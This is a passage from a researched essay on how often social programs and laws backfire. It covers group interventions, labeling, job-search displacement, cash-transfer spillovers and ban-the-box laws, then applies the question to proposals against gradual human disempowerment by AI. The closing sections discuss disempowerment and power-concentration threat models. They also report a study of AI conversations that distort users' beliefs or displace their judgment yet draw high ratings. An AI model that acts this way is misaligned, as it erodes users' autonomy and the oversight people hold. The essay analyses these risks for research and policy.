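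A better test is to give the same program to some children in groups and to others individually. Lochman, Dishion and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence-Based Preventive Intervention for Preadolescent Aggressive Children*, did this with Coping Power, a course in problem solving and self-control. They randomly assigned 20 schools, with 360 aggressive fourth-graders in total, to offer the course either in groups of six or in individual sessions. A year after the course, children in both formats were behaving better, but teachers reported more improvement in those seen individually. Group sessions were less effective mainly for children who had poor self-control at the start.

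*Substance Use Outcomes from Two Formats of a Cognitive-Behavioral Intervention* (Lochman, Boxmeyer and colleagues, 2021) reports that by the four-year follow-up, self-control no longer significantly affected which format improved behavior more. Over six years, drug and alcohol use grew more slowly among children with poor self-control if they had individual sessions, and among the other children if they met in groups. The trial had no untreated children, so it can't show whether the groups harmed anyone, but it suggests that some children may benefit less from group sessions than from individual ones. The children were also about ten years old, while Dishion thought the danger was greatest in early adolescence.

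Researchers disagree about who is most likely to be harmed. *When interventions harm* says that high-risk youths are more vulnerable than low-risk ones. Two years later, Poulin, Dishion and Burraston (2001), in *3-Year Iatrogenic Effects*, found that the Oregon program did the most harm to teenagers who had started with little delinquency. Both could be true, since everyone in the program was high-risk by its own standards. But a program designer would struggle to use these findings to decide whom to exclude.

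The evidence about the setting is better. Welsh and Rocque describe a study of an after-school program in which observers recorded nearly 400 activities in five-minute intervals. Children often rewarded one another's misbehavior, and did so more when an activity had little structure. This supports the first step of the theory, but it does not show that the children later committed more offenses.

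Welsh and Rocque's own count can't show whether group programs are more likely to backfire, because it has no matching breakdown for the programs that did no harm. Of the 19 harmful crime prevention programs that were clearly either group or individual, 14 used groups. If three-quarters of all crime prevention programs use groups, we should expect about that many even if groups add no risk. The 14 include all four of the programs for juveniles, but the other ten were for adults, for whom nobody had proposed the theory.

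Deviancy training probably happens in some programs, and adults should not leave troubled teenagers on their own together for long. But whether a program uses groups is a poor predictor of whether it will backfire.

### Labeling

Labeling theory holds that treating someone as a delinquent can make him one. After a court declares a teenager delinquent, police may arrest him for minor misbehavior they once ignored, and teachers and employers may become warier of him. With fewer chances at school and work, he has less to lose by breaking the law, and he may come to see himself as a criminal.

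Petrosino and colleagues reviewed trials of juvenile court processing, which raised reoffending slightly on average but did almost no harm in the fairest test, a comparison with simple release. The other measures in that comparison conflict. Teenagers sent to court committed more offenses, by 0.36 standard deviations across three trials, but their offenses were 0.02 standard deviations less severe across six. Even a clear result would not prove that being labeled delinquent did the damage, because Petrosino and colleagues note that courts may also introduce teenagers to more delinquent peers.

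Stronger evidence comes from adults in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, which includes Boston. Some prosecutors there drop many more minor cases than others. Agan, Doleac and Harvey used these differences to estimate the effect of prosecution on people whose cases could go either way. Dropping a nonviolent misdemeanor charge reduced their chance of a new criminal complaint within two years by 53%. The effect was largest for people with no criminal record, which fits the theory because they had a clean record to lose.

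An effect that large is hard to dismiss, so prosecuting these people backfired if the aim was to prevent further crime. But the finding applies only to borderline cases, and whether someone faces a new complaint depends partly on how closely the police are watching. It also doesn't show how prosecution led to more complaints, since a criminal record can keep someone out of work even if he never thinks of himself as a criminal.

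Labels can also do harm outside the courts. The wage vouchers in Dayton apparently made job seekers harder to hire, and may have done so by labeling them. The designer of any targeted program can ask what an outsider would conclude about the people in it.

### Disappointed expectations

Joan McCord suspected that the Cambridge-Somerville counselors had led boys to expect more from life than they would get. Her only evidence came from questionnaires, but two recent trials tracked participants' hopes more closely.

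*The search for good jobs* (Bandiera, Bassi and colleagues, 2025) tracked young job seekers in Uganda for six years. Some received vocational training, which made them more optimistic, so they searched harder and aimed at better firms. Others received the same training plus an offer to match them with employers. Few employers called back, and these job seekers became discouraged. They searched less, aimed lower and ended up at worse firms than those who received only the training.

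*How do Digital Platforms affect Employment and Job Search?* (Kelley, Ksoll and Magruder, 2023) reports an experiment in India that gave randomly chosen graduates of vocational courses access to an online job platform. The graduates raised the lowest wage they would accept and worked significantly less while they waited for better offers. When those offers did not come, some graduates lowered their expectations and went back to work.

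The damage came from hope in India and from the loss of hope in Uganda, so a designer who knew only that expectations matter could not have predicted the direction of either result. Both programs implied that good jobs were coming when few were. The Ugandan comparison shows only that matching removed some of the benefit of training, so people who got both may still have been better off than people who got neither.

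### Time taken from something better

A program always takes the place of something else. Job training leaves less time to look for work, which is why its early results can look bad. If people give up something more useful than the program, taking part leaves them worse off, even if the program is good.

*Cognitive and Noncognitive Costs of Day Care at Age 0–2 for Children in Advantaged Families* (Fort, Ichino and Zanella, 2020) examines day care centers in Bologna, Italy. The centers admitted families up to a cutoff, so the economists could compare children whose families fell just on either side of it. Each extra month of day care before age three lowered a child's IQ at ages 8 to 14 by about 0.05 SD. The loss was larger in richer families. The economists suggest that day care gave these children less one-to-one time with an adult, and that this time was especially valuable in well-off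 homes.

The same day care could help a child who would otherwise get little attention, so the finding does not count against day care in general. Parents also use day care so they can work, which makes a lower IQ a side effect rather than a backfire. Still, this mechanism is the easiest to check in advance, because a designer can ask likely participants what they would otherwise do with the time.

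### Risk compensation

People who feel safer may take more risks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, canceling the benefit. Researchers later found that Munich taxis with antilock brakes crashed about as often as those without, and that their drivers took more risks.

Even these results are only null results. For a safety device to backfire on its users, they would have to take so much more risk that they ended up in more danger than before, and they would have little reason to do that unless they overestimated how much the device protected them. Drivers who take more risk can still put pedestrians in more danger, because the device does not protect pedestrians.

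Seat belts, the best-known case, may not make drivers careless at all. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, compared American states as they introduced the laws. They found that wearing belts reduced deaths, though by less than the government had claimed, and found no significant sign that it made drivers careless.

### Resistance to being told what to do

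In the 1960s the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel their freedom is threatened try to reassert it, often by doing what they were told not to do. He called this reactance. The theory predicts that heavy-handed campaigns will backfire, especially with teenagers.

The US government's anti-drug advertising is probably the most expensive program that appears to have backfired. Congress spent nearly $1 billion on it between 1998 and 2004. *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on Youths* (Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues, 2008) used four rounds of interviews with a national sample of young people. Most of its analyses found no effect. In some, young people who had seen more of the ads were later less determined to avoid marijuana, and in one period they were more likely to start using it.

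Nobody had assigned the ads at random, and with so many analyses, a few bad results could be due to chance. Besides reactance, another possible explanation is that a constant stream of ads against marijuana may have convinced teenagers that everyone else was using it.

### The backfire that faded

For years the most famous example of people resisting a message was a correction that strengthened a false belief. Nyhan and Reifler (2010) described this in *When Corrections Fail*. In 2005 they gave 130 students a mock news article suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion, and some students then read a correction. About a third of the conservatives who saw no correction believed Iraq had the weapons, compared with about two-thirds of those who saw one. The explanation was that people silently argue against unwelcome facts and come to hold their original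 belief more strongly.

The finding came from a few dozen conservative students. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the test with different wording, conservatives as a whole did not react this way, although a correction about tax cuts did seem to backfire. But the idea spread widely. In 2011, *The Debunking Handbook*, a popular guide for people who correct misinformation, warned of several kinds of backfire.

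In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) then tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,100 people, choosing the divisive topics on which a backfire seemed most likely. No correction caused one, and people of all political views moved toward the facts on average. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) reviewed the wider literature in *Searching for the Backfire Effect* and concluded that backfire effects seldom replicate and may often come from unreliable questions. Nyhan and Reifler later joined Wood and Porter for a study that also found that corrections made beliefs more accurate.

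The 2020 edition of *The Debunking Handbook* tells readers not to avoid correcting false claims for fear of a backfire. Before then, anyone who followed the earlier warnings about backfires too closely may have left false claims uncorrected. People often forget corrections and rarely change their vote because of them, but those are reasons to expect a small effect rather than a harmful one.

### Can anyone predict the result?

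The designers of the Adolescent Transitions Program were experts on how teenagers influence one another, and they meant to use that influence to help them. "We hypothesized the opposite of what we found," Dishion told Williams. But according to Weiss and colleagues, researchers had published concerns about bringing delinquent teenagers together as early as 1975. Someone has usually predicted harm from any given program, so testing whether harm can be foreseen means checking whether such predictions are right more often than chance.

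Few studies have directly tested whether people can foresee that a program will backfire. In most, forecasters predict how large an effect will be or which version of a program will do best, and their accuracy depends on the setting. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academics to predict how 15 ways of motivating people would affect their effort at a dull typing task. The average forecast matched the results well, with a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match. Milkman, Gromet and colleagues (2021), in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, tested 54 programs on some 61,000 members of a gym chain, and outside judges could not predict which ones would get people to exercise more.

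AI models can now make such forecasts too. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the 476 actual effects and were at least as good as those of human forecasters. They were just as good for unpublished experiments, which the model could not have seen in training. GPT-4 is several generations old, so current models may do better. But these experiments mostly measured how people answered a survey right after reading something, which is much easier to predict than how a child will be doing three years after a program.

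The correlation between predicted and actual effects can be used to estimate roughly how often predictions get the direction right. If both follow bell curves centered on zero, they have the same sign in a share of cases equal to 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation. A correlation of 0.77 gives 78%, and 0.85 gives 82%. For real development programs, Vivalt found that earlier studies predict the direction correctly only 61% of the time.

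Even 82% would be less useful than it sounds, because serious harm is rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 programs with widely varying effects, 67 did more than 0.10 SD of harm. Suppose a panel of forecasters correctly flagged 80% of those and wrongly flagged 20% of the rest. It would flag about 54 seriously harmful programs and 187 others, so more than three-quarters of its warnings would be false. A forecaster who never predicted serious harm would be right 93% of the time but would miss all 67 seriously harmful programs.

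A program's type is one of the better clues to whether it will backfire, since the harmful results in Welsh and Rocque's count clustered in a few types, such as boot camps and Scared Straight. A new program therefore deserves more suspicion if its type has often failed than if only its theory is worrying.

### Dark logic models

Program designers often draw a logic model, a chart of the steps that should lead from an activity to its intended result. In *‘Dark logic’*, Bonell, Jamal and colleagues (2015) proposed that designers also chart the steps that could lead to harm. To find those steps, designers would use social theory about how people might respond, compare the program with similar ones, and ask local people how it could go wrong.

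One example is a youth program in England whose aims included reducing teenage pregnancy. It gave 13- to 15-year-olds thought to be at risk a mix of education, advice and activities. In a matched comparison, 16% of the girls in the program later reported a pregnancy, against 6% of girls elsewhere. The girls were not randomly assigned, so those in the program may have been at higher risk from the start. But a dark logic model could have included two plausible ways for the program to cause harm: it brought girls at risk into contact with one another, and it labeled them as likely to fail.

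Bonell and his colleagues drew up their model after they knew the result, which made the right mechanism much easier to pick. Nobody seems to have tested whether teams that draw such models beforehand predict harm better or cause less of it. This would be easy to test by having a random half of the teams in a funding round draw one. Until then, the argument for dark logic models is that they take little effort. But a list of plausible harms could frighten people away from good programs, because every mechanism in this section, including the one about corrections, would look convincing in such a model.

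That danger is smaller if designers use the list to decide what to measure, instead of whether to proceed. Welsh and Rocque point out that researchers can stop a trial early if people in the program are falling behind. At the end of the 12-week Oregon program, family conflict had decreased and teachers saw no change in delinquency. The only warning came from answers to a question about smoking, and researchers would have missed it if they hadn't asked.

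## Does evidence about single programs apply to society-wide policies?

The counts in the earlier sections come almost entirely from comparing people in a program with similar people outside it. Forrester warned about how a whole city or country reacts to a remedy. A defender could accept every count and still argue that trials can't detect the kind of harm he meant.

The objection is serious because a trial measures the difference between two groups that usually live in the same economy, and anything that hurts both groups equally leaves that difference unchanged. Suppose a city gave new apartments to half of its applicants by lottery, and newcomers then crowded the local job market, as in Forrester's model. Winners and losers of the lottery would both find it harder to get work, but comparing them would show only that the winners had better apartments.

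### A program that succeeds and helps nobody

Suppose a city has 20,000 job seekers and 8,000 openings, so 40% of them find work within a year. Officials choose 1,000 people at random and coach them to write better applications. Of these, 450 find work, compared with the 400 who would have without coaching. Employers create no new jobs, so 50 fewer of the other 19,000 people find work.

| | No program | 1,000 people coached | Everyone coached |
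|---|---|---|---|
| Coached people who find work | – | 450 of 1,000 (45.0%) | 8,000 of 20,000 (40.0%) |
| Other people who find work | 8,000 of 20,000 (40.0%) | 7,550 of 19,000 (39.7%) | – |
| Total | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

The trial measures a statistically significant gain of 5.3 percentage points, close to the participants' true gain of five points, but total employment in the city does not change. The 50 lost jobs lower the other group's employment rate by only about a quarter of a point, so hardly anyone would notice them. If the result led officials to coach everyone, they would pay for 20,000 courses without raising employment.

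The trial's error grows with the share of people in the program. If the city coached half of the job seekers and 45% of those it coached found work, only 35% of the others would. The trial would then show a gain of ten points, twice the participants' real gain of five.

This kind of displacement turns an apparent success into a null result. Coaching would backfire citywide only if other people lost more than one job for each job that participants gained. Spillovers can also be favorable, and a trial then understates the benefit. If participants spend their new wages in shops owned by neighbors in the comparison group, those neighbors do better too, which narrows the gap between the groups.

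### Job seekers in France and Sweden

Researchers can detect spillovers, which are a program's effects on people who don't receive it, by randomizing twice. They first randomly choose how many people in each town will get the program, and then which people. They then compare untreated people in towns that have the program with people in towns that don't.

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) used this design in 235 French labor markets. The program offered intensive help from private agencies to young graduates who had been looking for work for at least six months. In each labor market, the researchers offered it to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the eligible job seekers.

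Among people who had no job at the start, those offered the program were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job after eight months than eligible people in the same areas who were not offered it. But the people not offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than job seekers in areas without the program. People offered the program were therefore only about 0.4 points more likely to have a stable job than job seekers in areas without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

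Crépon and colleagues estimate that for every 1,000 people who took part, 36 found a stable job because of the program and 48 others missed out on one. In an ordinary trial, the program would have appeared to create 57 jobs. The net loss of 12 jobs could easily be due to chance, so this is a null result for the labor market as a whole. The participants' advantage had disappeared by 12 months.

The evidence of displacement is weaker than these figures suggest. The 2.1-point loss was significant only at the looser 10% level, and the effect appeared among men but not women. It also did not clearly grow with the share of people offered help, although the trial was too small to test this well. The estimated loss seems too large, probably because of chance. If each job that participants gained had been taken from an untreated person in the study, the untreated would have been about 1.6 points worse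 off. The expected loss is even smaller because some of those jobs should have been taken from less educated or more recently unemployed people, whom the researchers could not track.

The pattern across areas is more convincing. Where unemployment was high and the 2008 recession had begun, untreated people were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a stable job, a significantly worse result than in other places and periods. Displacement was not significant elsewhere. This makes sense, because one applicant's success hurts other applicants more when there are few openings.

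A Swedish trial of a milder program found the same problem in a much larger sample. Cheung, Egebark and colleagues (2019), in *Does Job Search Assistance Reduce Unemployment?*, studied about 58,000 newly unemployed people at 72 employment offices. Half of the offices called a randomly chosen share of their job seekers, usually half, to extra meetings with a caseworker. The people called left unemployment at a 4.6% higher rate, mainly because caseworkers pointed them to suitable openings early. People at the same offices who weren't called left at a 3.8% lower rate than people at offices without the extra meetings.

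Displacement therefore canceled most, but not all, of the benefit. A later overview, *Evaluating active labour market policies using randomised control trials* (2026), reports that ignoring displacement would have overstated the average effect by 89%. Cheung and colleagues checked how the offices used their resources and found no sign that help had shifted away from the untreated, so the untreated must have lost out through competition in the job market.

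These two trials are a reason to lower the favorable averages for job programs in the earlier comparison of fields, because most of the studies behind those averages could not detect displacement.

### Cash in Kenya and the Philippines

In Kenya the spillovers added to the benefit. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households in a rural area of 653 villages. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, randomly chose which villages got money and varied the share in each cluster, either one-third or two-thirds. At their peak the payments equaled about 16% of a year's economic output in the villages that received them.

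Eighteen months after the payments began, households that had received nothing were spending 13% more because of the program. Recipients' spending had risen by a roughly similar amount, so a trial that compared only these two groups might have found little or no effect. The money had spread through local businesses, which sold more and paid more in wages. Prices rose by only 0.1% on average. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar paid out raised local economic activity by about $2.50.

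One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly, which is a reason for some caution. But the team filed analysis plans in advance and collected its own data on households, businesses and prices.

A cash program for poor households in the Philippines harmed children in households that did not qualify. *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Ineligible Children* (Filmer, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) found that the payments raised the price of perishable foods in some markets. Stunting (being very short for one's age because of poor nutrition) rose by 11 percentage points among the ineligible children, from about 32% to 43%. The harm was still present two and a half years after the program began.

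An ordinary comparison between the recipients' children and their neighbors' children would have been badly misleading, because it would have counted the neighbors' losses as the recipients' gains. The program backfired on child nutrition overall only if the neighbors' children lost more than the recipients' children gained.

Isolation may explain much of the difference between the two countries. The harm in the Philippines was largest in remote villages and where the payments were large relative to the local economy. The Kenyan villages are close together and near a main road, so traders can bring in more goods when demand rises. The World Bank (2019) mentions research that also found harm in Malawi, with more food insecurity among people who did not take part in the Social Action Fund.

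### Does crime move around the corner?

Extra police on one street might only push offenders onto the next one. Researchers test for this by also counting crimes in the surrounding area and comparing the change there with the change around similar streets that got no extra police.

*Crime place policy and politics*, the survey of 17 reviews mentioned earlier, describes several such tests. One review covers 34 studies of problem-oriented policing, in which officers look for the cause of repeated trouble at a place and try to remove it. Crime and disorder fell by 34% on average, with no significant displacement and some evidence that nearby areas improved too. A review of patrols at crime hot spots reached the same conclusion about nearby areas. If offenders stay away from the whole neighborhood because they don't know exactly where the police are, a comparison with adjacent streets will understate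 the benefit.

The evidence is more mixed for other measures. Of 15 street lighting studies that looked for displacement, five found some. Another review examined larger areas, such as neighborhoods and whole cities, where Forrester's concern is more relevant. It found no significant displacement on average, but none of its 33 studies was randomized. Tests that count crime in the surrounding streets also miss offenders who move across town or switch to another kind of crime.

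Spillovers canceled most or all of the benefit in the job search trials, added to it in Kenya and probably in policing, and did serious damage in the Philippines. This is evidence against presuming that attempts to fix social problems generally make them worse. But the programs are not a random sample, since researchers tend to measure spillovers where they already suspect them. The studies of jobs and cash also follow towns and villages for less than three years, while Forrester expected some of the damage to take more than ten years to appear.

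### Laws as natural experiments

A law usually covers everyone in a state or country, so researchers can seldom randomize it. They rely on natural experiments, in which events outside their control expose some people to a policy and not others. If some states pass a law and others don't, researchers can compare how outcomes change in the two sets of states. This captures reactions that spread through a whole state, which an ordinary trial would miss. But states choose when to pass laws, often in response to the problem that researchers want to measure.

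"Ban the box" laws are among the best-known suspected backfires. They stop employers from asking about criminal records until late in the hiring process, and are named after the box that applicants tick to disclose a record. Doleac and Hansen (2020) write in *The Unintended Consequences of “Ban the Box”* that the laws are mainly meant to help people with records find work, and secondarily to reduce racial gaps in employment. The danger is that employers who can't see records will guess who has one, and turn away applicants from groups in which records are more common.

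*Does “Ban the Box” Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?*, a working paper by Doleac and Hansen, estimated that the laws lowered employment by 3.4 percentage points among young, low-skilled black men and by 2.3 points among young, low-skilled Hispanic men. A field experiment by Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr supports the proposed mechanism. Employers who had previously asked about criminal records relied more on race once they could not, according to the Washington Examiner's *Study: ‘Ban the Box’ Can Increase Racial Discrimination*. Doleac points out that because the experiment was randomized, the researchers could attribute its results to the removal of criminal histories from application forms.

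Two other economists, Daniel Shoag and Stan Veuger, reached the opposite conclusion about employment. The Washington Examiner reports that they found the laws helped low-skilled black workers and probably harmed women, who are less likely to have a criminal record.

*Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (Burton and Wasser, 2025) found that Doleac and Hansen had miscoded some of the laws. After the correction, one national survey, the Current Population Survey, still showed about the same harm, but another, the American Community Survey, no longer showed a significant effect. This survey is much larger and should have been better at detecting harm of that size. The difference between the two results was also significant, and Burton and Wasser could not fully explain it.

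The harm to employment is therefore unproven, though the field experiment is still good evidence that some employers discriminate more. Even if the original estimate is right, it shows only that the policy backfired on its secondary aim. The estimate covers young men in general, so it doesn't measure whether those with criminal records became more likely to find work.

An older dispute concerns the Americans with Disabilities Act, a 1990 law that forbids employers to discriminate against disabled people and requires them to make reasonable accommodations, such as altered equipment or schedules. In 2001 the economists Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Angrist reported that employment among disabled men of working age and disabled women under 40 had dropped sharply after the law took effect. They thought the cost of accommodations and the risk of lawsuits had made employers reluctant to hire disabled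 people. The drop was larger in states with more discrimination complaints, which fits that explanation.

More disabled people were also starting to receive government benefits at the time, which could have reduced employment even without the law. Acemoglu and Angrist judged that benefits could not explain the whole decline. Some states already had similar protections, so the federal law changed less there. Christine Jolls and J. J. Prescott used this difference between states and concluded in 2004 that the accommodation rule had probably caused the immediate drop, but that the continuing decline might have had other causes.

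The law's effect is also hard to measure. Surveys often identify disabled people by asking whether a health condition limits their work. A worker whose employer makes the right accommodation may start answering no, which would lower the employment rate among those who still answer yes, even though the law had helped. Because the law covered the whole country, researchers had to compare disabled workers with other workers in the same job market. If employers hired others in place of disabled applicants, that comparison would overstate the disabled workers' losses, just as displacement inflates the result of a trial.

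### Has anyone scored laws in general?

Two disputed cases can't show how often laws backfire, and neither can a longer list of famous ones. In a book described by the Cato Institute, the economist Thomas Hall writes that policies' unintended consequences are "very often" seriously adverse. But the book examines only four cases, including the federal income tax, and Hall chose them to illustrate unintended consequences.

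A fair count would start with a list of every law a legislature passed in a given period. Researchers would draw a random sample, record what each law was supposed to achieve, and look for a credible comparison. Nobody seems to have done this. Many laws would have to be excluded for lack of a credible comparison, either because nobody collected suitable data or because the law took effect everywhere at once.

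The closest evidence on this question is Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, which summarizes 224 studies of treaties between more than two countries. Trade and finance treaties generally achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average, similar to what Rossi said about social programs.

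The review also found possible backfires. Poirier and Hoffman associate the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with more harmful effects than any other treaty, including an increase in child labor. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them. If so, some of the apparent harm may be due to which governments signed, or when, rather than to the treaty. Nearly every country has now ratified the convention, so researchers have few countries outside it to compare with its members.

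Even this review doesn't establish how often treaties backfire. It covers only treaties that someone chose to evaluate, out of more than 250,000 in existence, and the summary does not give the share that had significantly harmful effects. Evaluators might favor treaties that look like failures, or important ones that governments worked hard to enforce, so we can't tell whether the selection would make a count too high or too low. How often laws backfire is also unknown, and the 3% to 7% from reviews of programs should not be treated as an estimate for them.

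### What changes when a program grows

Many society-wide policies begin as small programs, so it would help to know how results change with scale. Delivery often gets worse as programs expand. This happened in the failed copies of the Baltimore payments to released prisoners. The French trial had a similar problem before anyone had expanded it. In July 2008 the labor ministry offered private agencies a separate, more profitable contract. The agencies then almost stopped running the program being tested, so the researchers had to leave the later participants out of their analysis.

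Motivation is also harder to sustain when taking part is compulsory. In Sweden, the employment service required the selected offices to join the trial, and some lacked enthusiasm, according to *Evaluating active labour market policies using randomised control trials*. A trial limited to willing offices would have been easier to run, but it couldn't have shown whether the policy would work in reluctant ones, as a national policy must.

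Participants also change when a single program becomes a society-wide policy. Only 35% of the French job seekers offered help accepted it. Crépon and colleagues warn that a national forecast would be too optimistic even after scaling down the effect on committed participants to account for low take-up, because people who decline the help also lose jobs to those who accept it.

Market responses are the hardest to predict because employers may not notice a small program. Cheung and colleagues fitted a model of the Swedish job market to their experimental results. It predicted that giving the extra meetings to every newly unemployed person would lower the unemployment rate by about 0.2 percentage points, despite the displacement, because creating jobs is more profitable when firms can fill them faster. Pieter Gautier and his colleagues had used a similar model for a Danish program and predicted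 that expanding it would raise unemployment.

These forecasts depend on assumptions about how firms behave, as Forrester's did, but the researchers could check parts of the forecasts against experiments. In Sweden, job openings grew more in areas with the extra meetings, mostly toward the end of the trial. When the researchers allowed for this delay, their model predicted a larger fall in unemployment, and the estimated effect on people's overall welfare changed from negative to positive. A short trial can therefore make an expanded program look worse than it would be. In the published version of the study, *Does Job Search Assistance Reduce Unemployment?*, Cheung, Egebark and colleagues (2025) likewise say that the assessment of the program depends partly on how firms react.

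A government that expands a program must also pay for it. Donors outside the area funded the Kenyan payments, which came to less than 0.1% of the national economy. A national program would need higher taxes, more borrowing or cuts elsewhere, each of which would reduce someone's spending. The program might also be large enough to affect interest rates or the value of the currency. Voters and interest groups could react, for instance by demanding the same payments for households just above the cutoff. So we can't infer much about what a national program would achieve from the gain of $2.50 per dollar.

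Governments can test for some of these responses as they expand a program by randomly choosing which districts start first. They can then compare the whole local economy in those districts with that in the districts still waiting, and stop the expansion if the early districts do worse. This comparison ends when the last district joins, so it misses harms that appear later. It also misses harms that reach every district at once.

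## Is backfire common enough to hold back action against AI disempowerment?

Most proposals to stop people from gradually losing influence to AI would apply to a whole country or school system at once, and researchers have tested very few of them. We can't use the record of social programs to estimate how often these proposals would backfire, that is, leave people with less influence than they would otherwise have had. But we can use it to estimate how harmful backfires would have to be before the risk became a good reason to do nothing. If these proposals had the same record as crime prevention programs, the average harm would have to be about 10.5 times the average benefit.

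### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of society even if no AI system tries to seize it. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human workers, taxpayers and customers. That dependence weakens as AI does more of the work better or more cheaply. An employer or ministry that keeps people in jobs AI could do will tend to lose out to one that doesn't.

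The losses also make one another worse. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. Kulveit and colleagues think the outcome could be effectively irreversible, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

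Kulveit and colleagues suggest some partial remedies. Governments could track how much influence people still have, require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax AI revenue. They could also make democratic processes faster and more representative, and give people AI delegates to argue for their interests. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that limits on AI often mean giving up something valuable, and that the more people give up, the more reason they have to evade the limits. In Hirschman's terms, this is a warning about futility, that the limits may not work, rather than perversity, that they may backfire.

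### Would society correct itself?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical reply, accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. It argues that if AI systems do what their owners want, the income from them will go to owners of capital, and the people who run the leading governments and AI companies will have the means and the motive to stay in control. It therefore considers extreme concentration of power much more likely than the disempowerment of all humans. The distinction matters for theory, but most people would lose their influence in either case.

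The reply also includes the best argument for waiting, which is that people can respond to these problems as they emerge, when they will understand them better and have more capable AI to help. But this works only if people can still act when they see the problem. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of restoring their influence. Waiting is therefore fairly safe while voters can still replace a government and courts can still overrule a company, and much less safe once they can't.

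Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that makes things worse but omit the feedback that slows disempowerment, as people notice what is happening to them, disagree about it and organize. Jedlička considers it implausible that a society would slide into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Recent events in New York give him some support. Parents, teachers and students there campaigned for a moratorium on AI in classrooms, and in September 2026 they got part of what they wanted.

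Individual users may not push back in the same way. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. The most common severe risk, a distorted view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these three harms. Such conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kind of user who sends feedback may have changed.

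The study has no comparison group, so it doesn't show that AI made anyone's judgment worse. It does suggest that a company that trains its AI on user ratings can't rely on those ratings to detect this problem.

### Which proposals have evidence behind them?

The table sorts the main proposals by what they would change. None of the evidence measures whether people keep their influence over society, so all of it is indirect.

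| Proposal | What it would change | Evidence on outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Required human oversight | Who makes the final decision | Over 100 experiments on how well people and AI do a task together |
| Limits on AI use | Where AI may do the work | No results yet from the 2026 school bans |
| Disclosure, labels and media-literacy lessons | What people know about what they read | Randomized experiments on belief and persuasion |
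| Income support | Who receives the money that AI earns | Trials of effects on work, stress and health |
| Stronger democratic institutions | Who can overrule companies and officials | No known trials of the proposals specific to AI |

### Human oversight can cost accuracy

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people alone, AI alone, and the two together did a task. On average, the combination did 0.23 SD worse than whichever of the two was better alone (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 SD worse).

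The combinations of humans and AI did considerably better than people alone, although people often misreport the result. Martech Zone, a marketing website, wrongly writes that combining the two produces worse outcomes than either working alone. The comparison with the better of the person and the AI is also slightly biased against the combination. If the two are equally good at a task, chance will put one of them ahead in any given experiment, and the combination is then compared with that higher score.

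When people were better than the AI at a task, adding the AI usually helped, but when the AI was better, giving people the final say made results worse (Clark, 2024, *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*). In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. Laws that require oversight are mostly about decisions, and MIT Sloan (2024), where the researchers work, reports that combinations often fell short at making decisions but showed promise in creative work.

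AI has improved greatly since mid-2023 and now outperforms people at many more tasks, so a rule that gives people the last word will reduce accuracy more often. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, describes the dilemma. Research since the 1950s has shown that statistical predictions can beat human judgment in some fields, which is a good reason to hand over more decisions, but people may end up with little influence if they keep doing so.

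In this debate the aim of oversight is to keep people in charge, so lower accuracy is a side effect rather than a backfire. Oversight would fail if the overseers approved whatever the AI recommended. It could even backfire if their signatures led everyone else to believe that people were still in control. The 106 experiments compared performance on tasks, so they don't show how likely that is.

A newer study suggests a better way to divide work between people and AI. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that pooled diagnoses from doctors and AI systems were more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone, because the two made different kinds of mistakes. A law could therefore require an official to reach a judgment before seeing the AI's answer,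 instead of approving the answer afterwards. But the study didn't involve real patients, and the advantage will shrink if AI stops making mistakes that doctors would catch.

### Labels and lessons that lower trust in the truth

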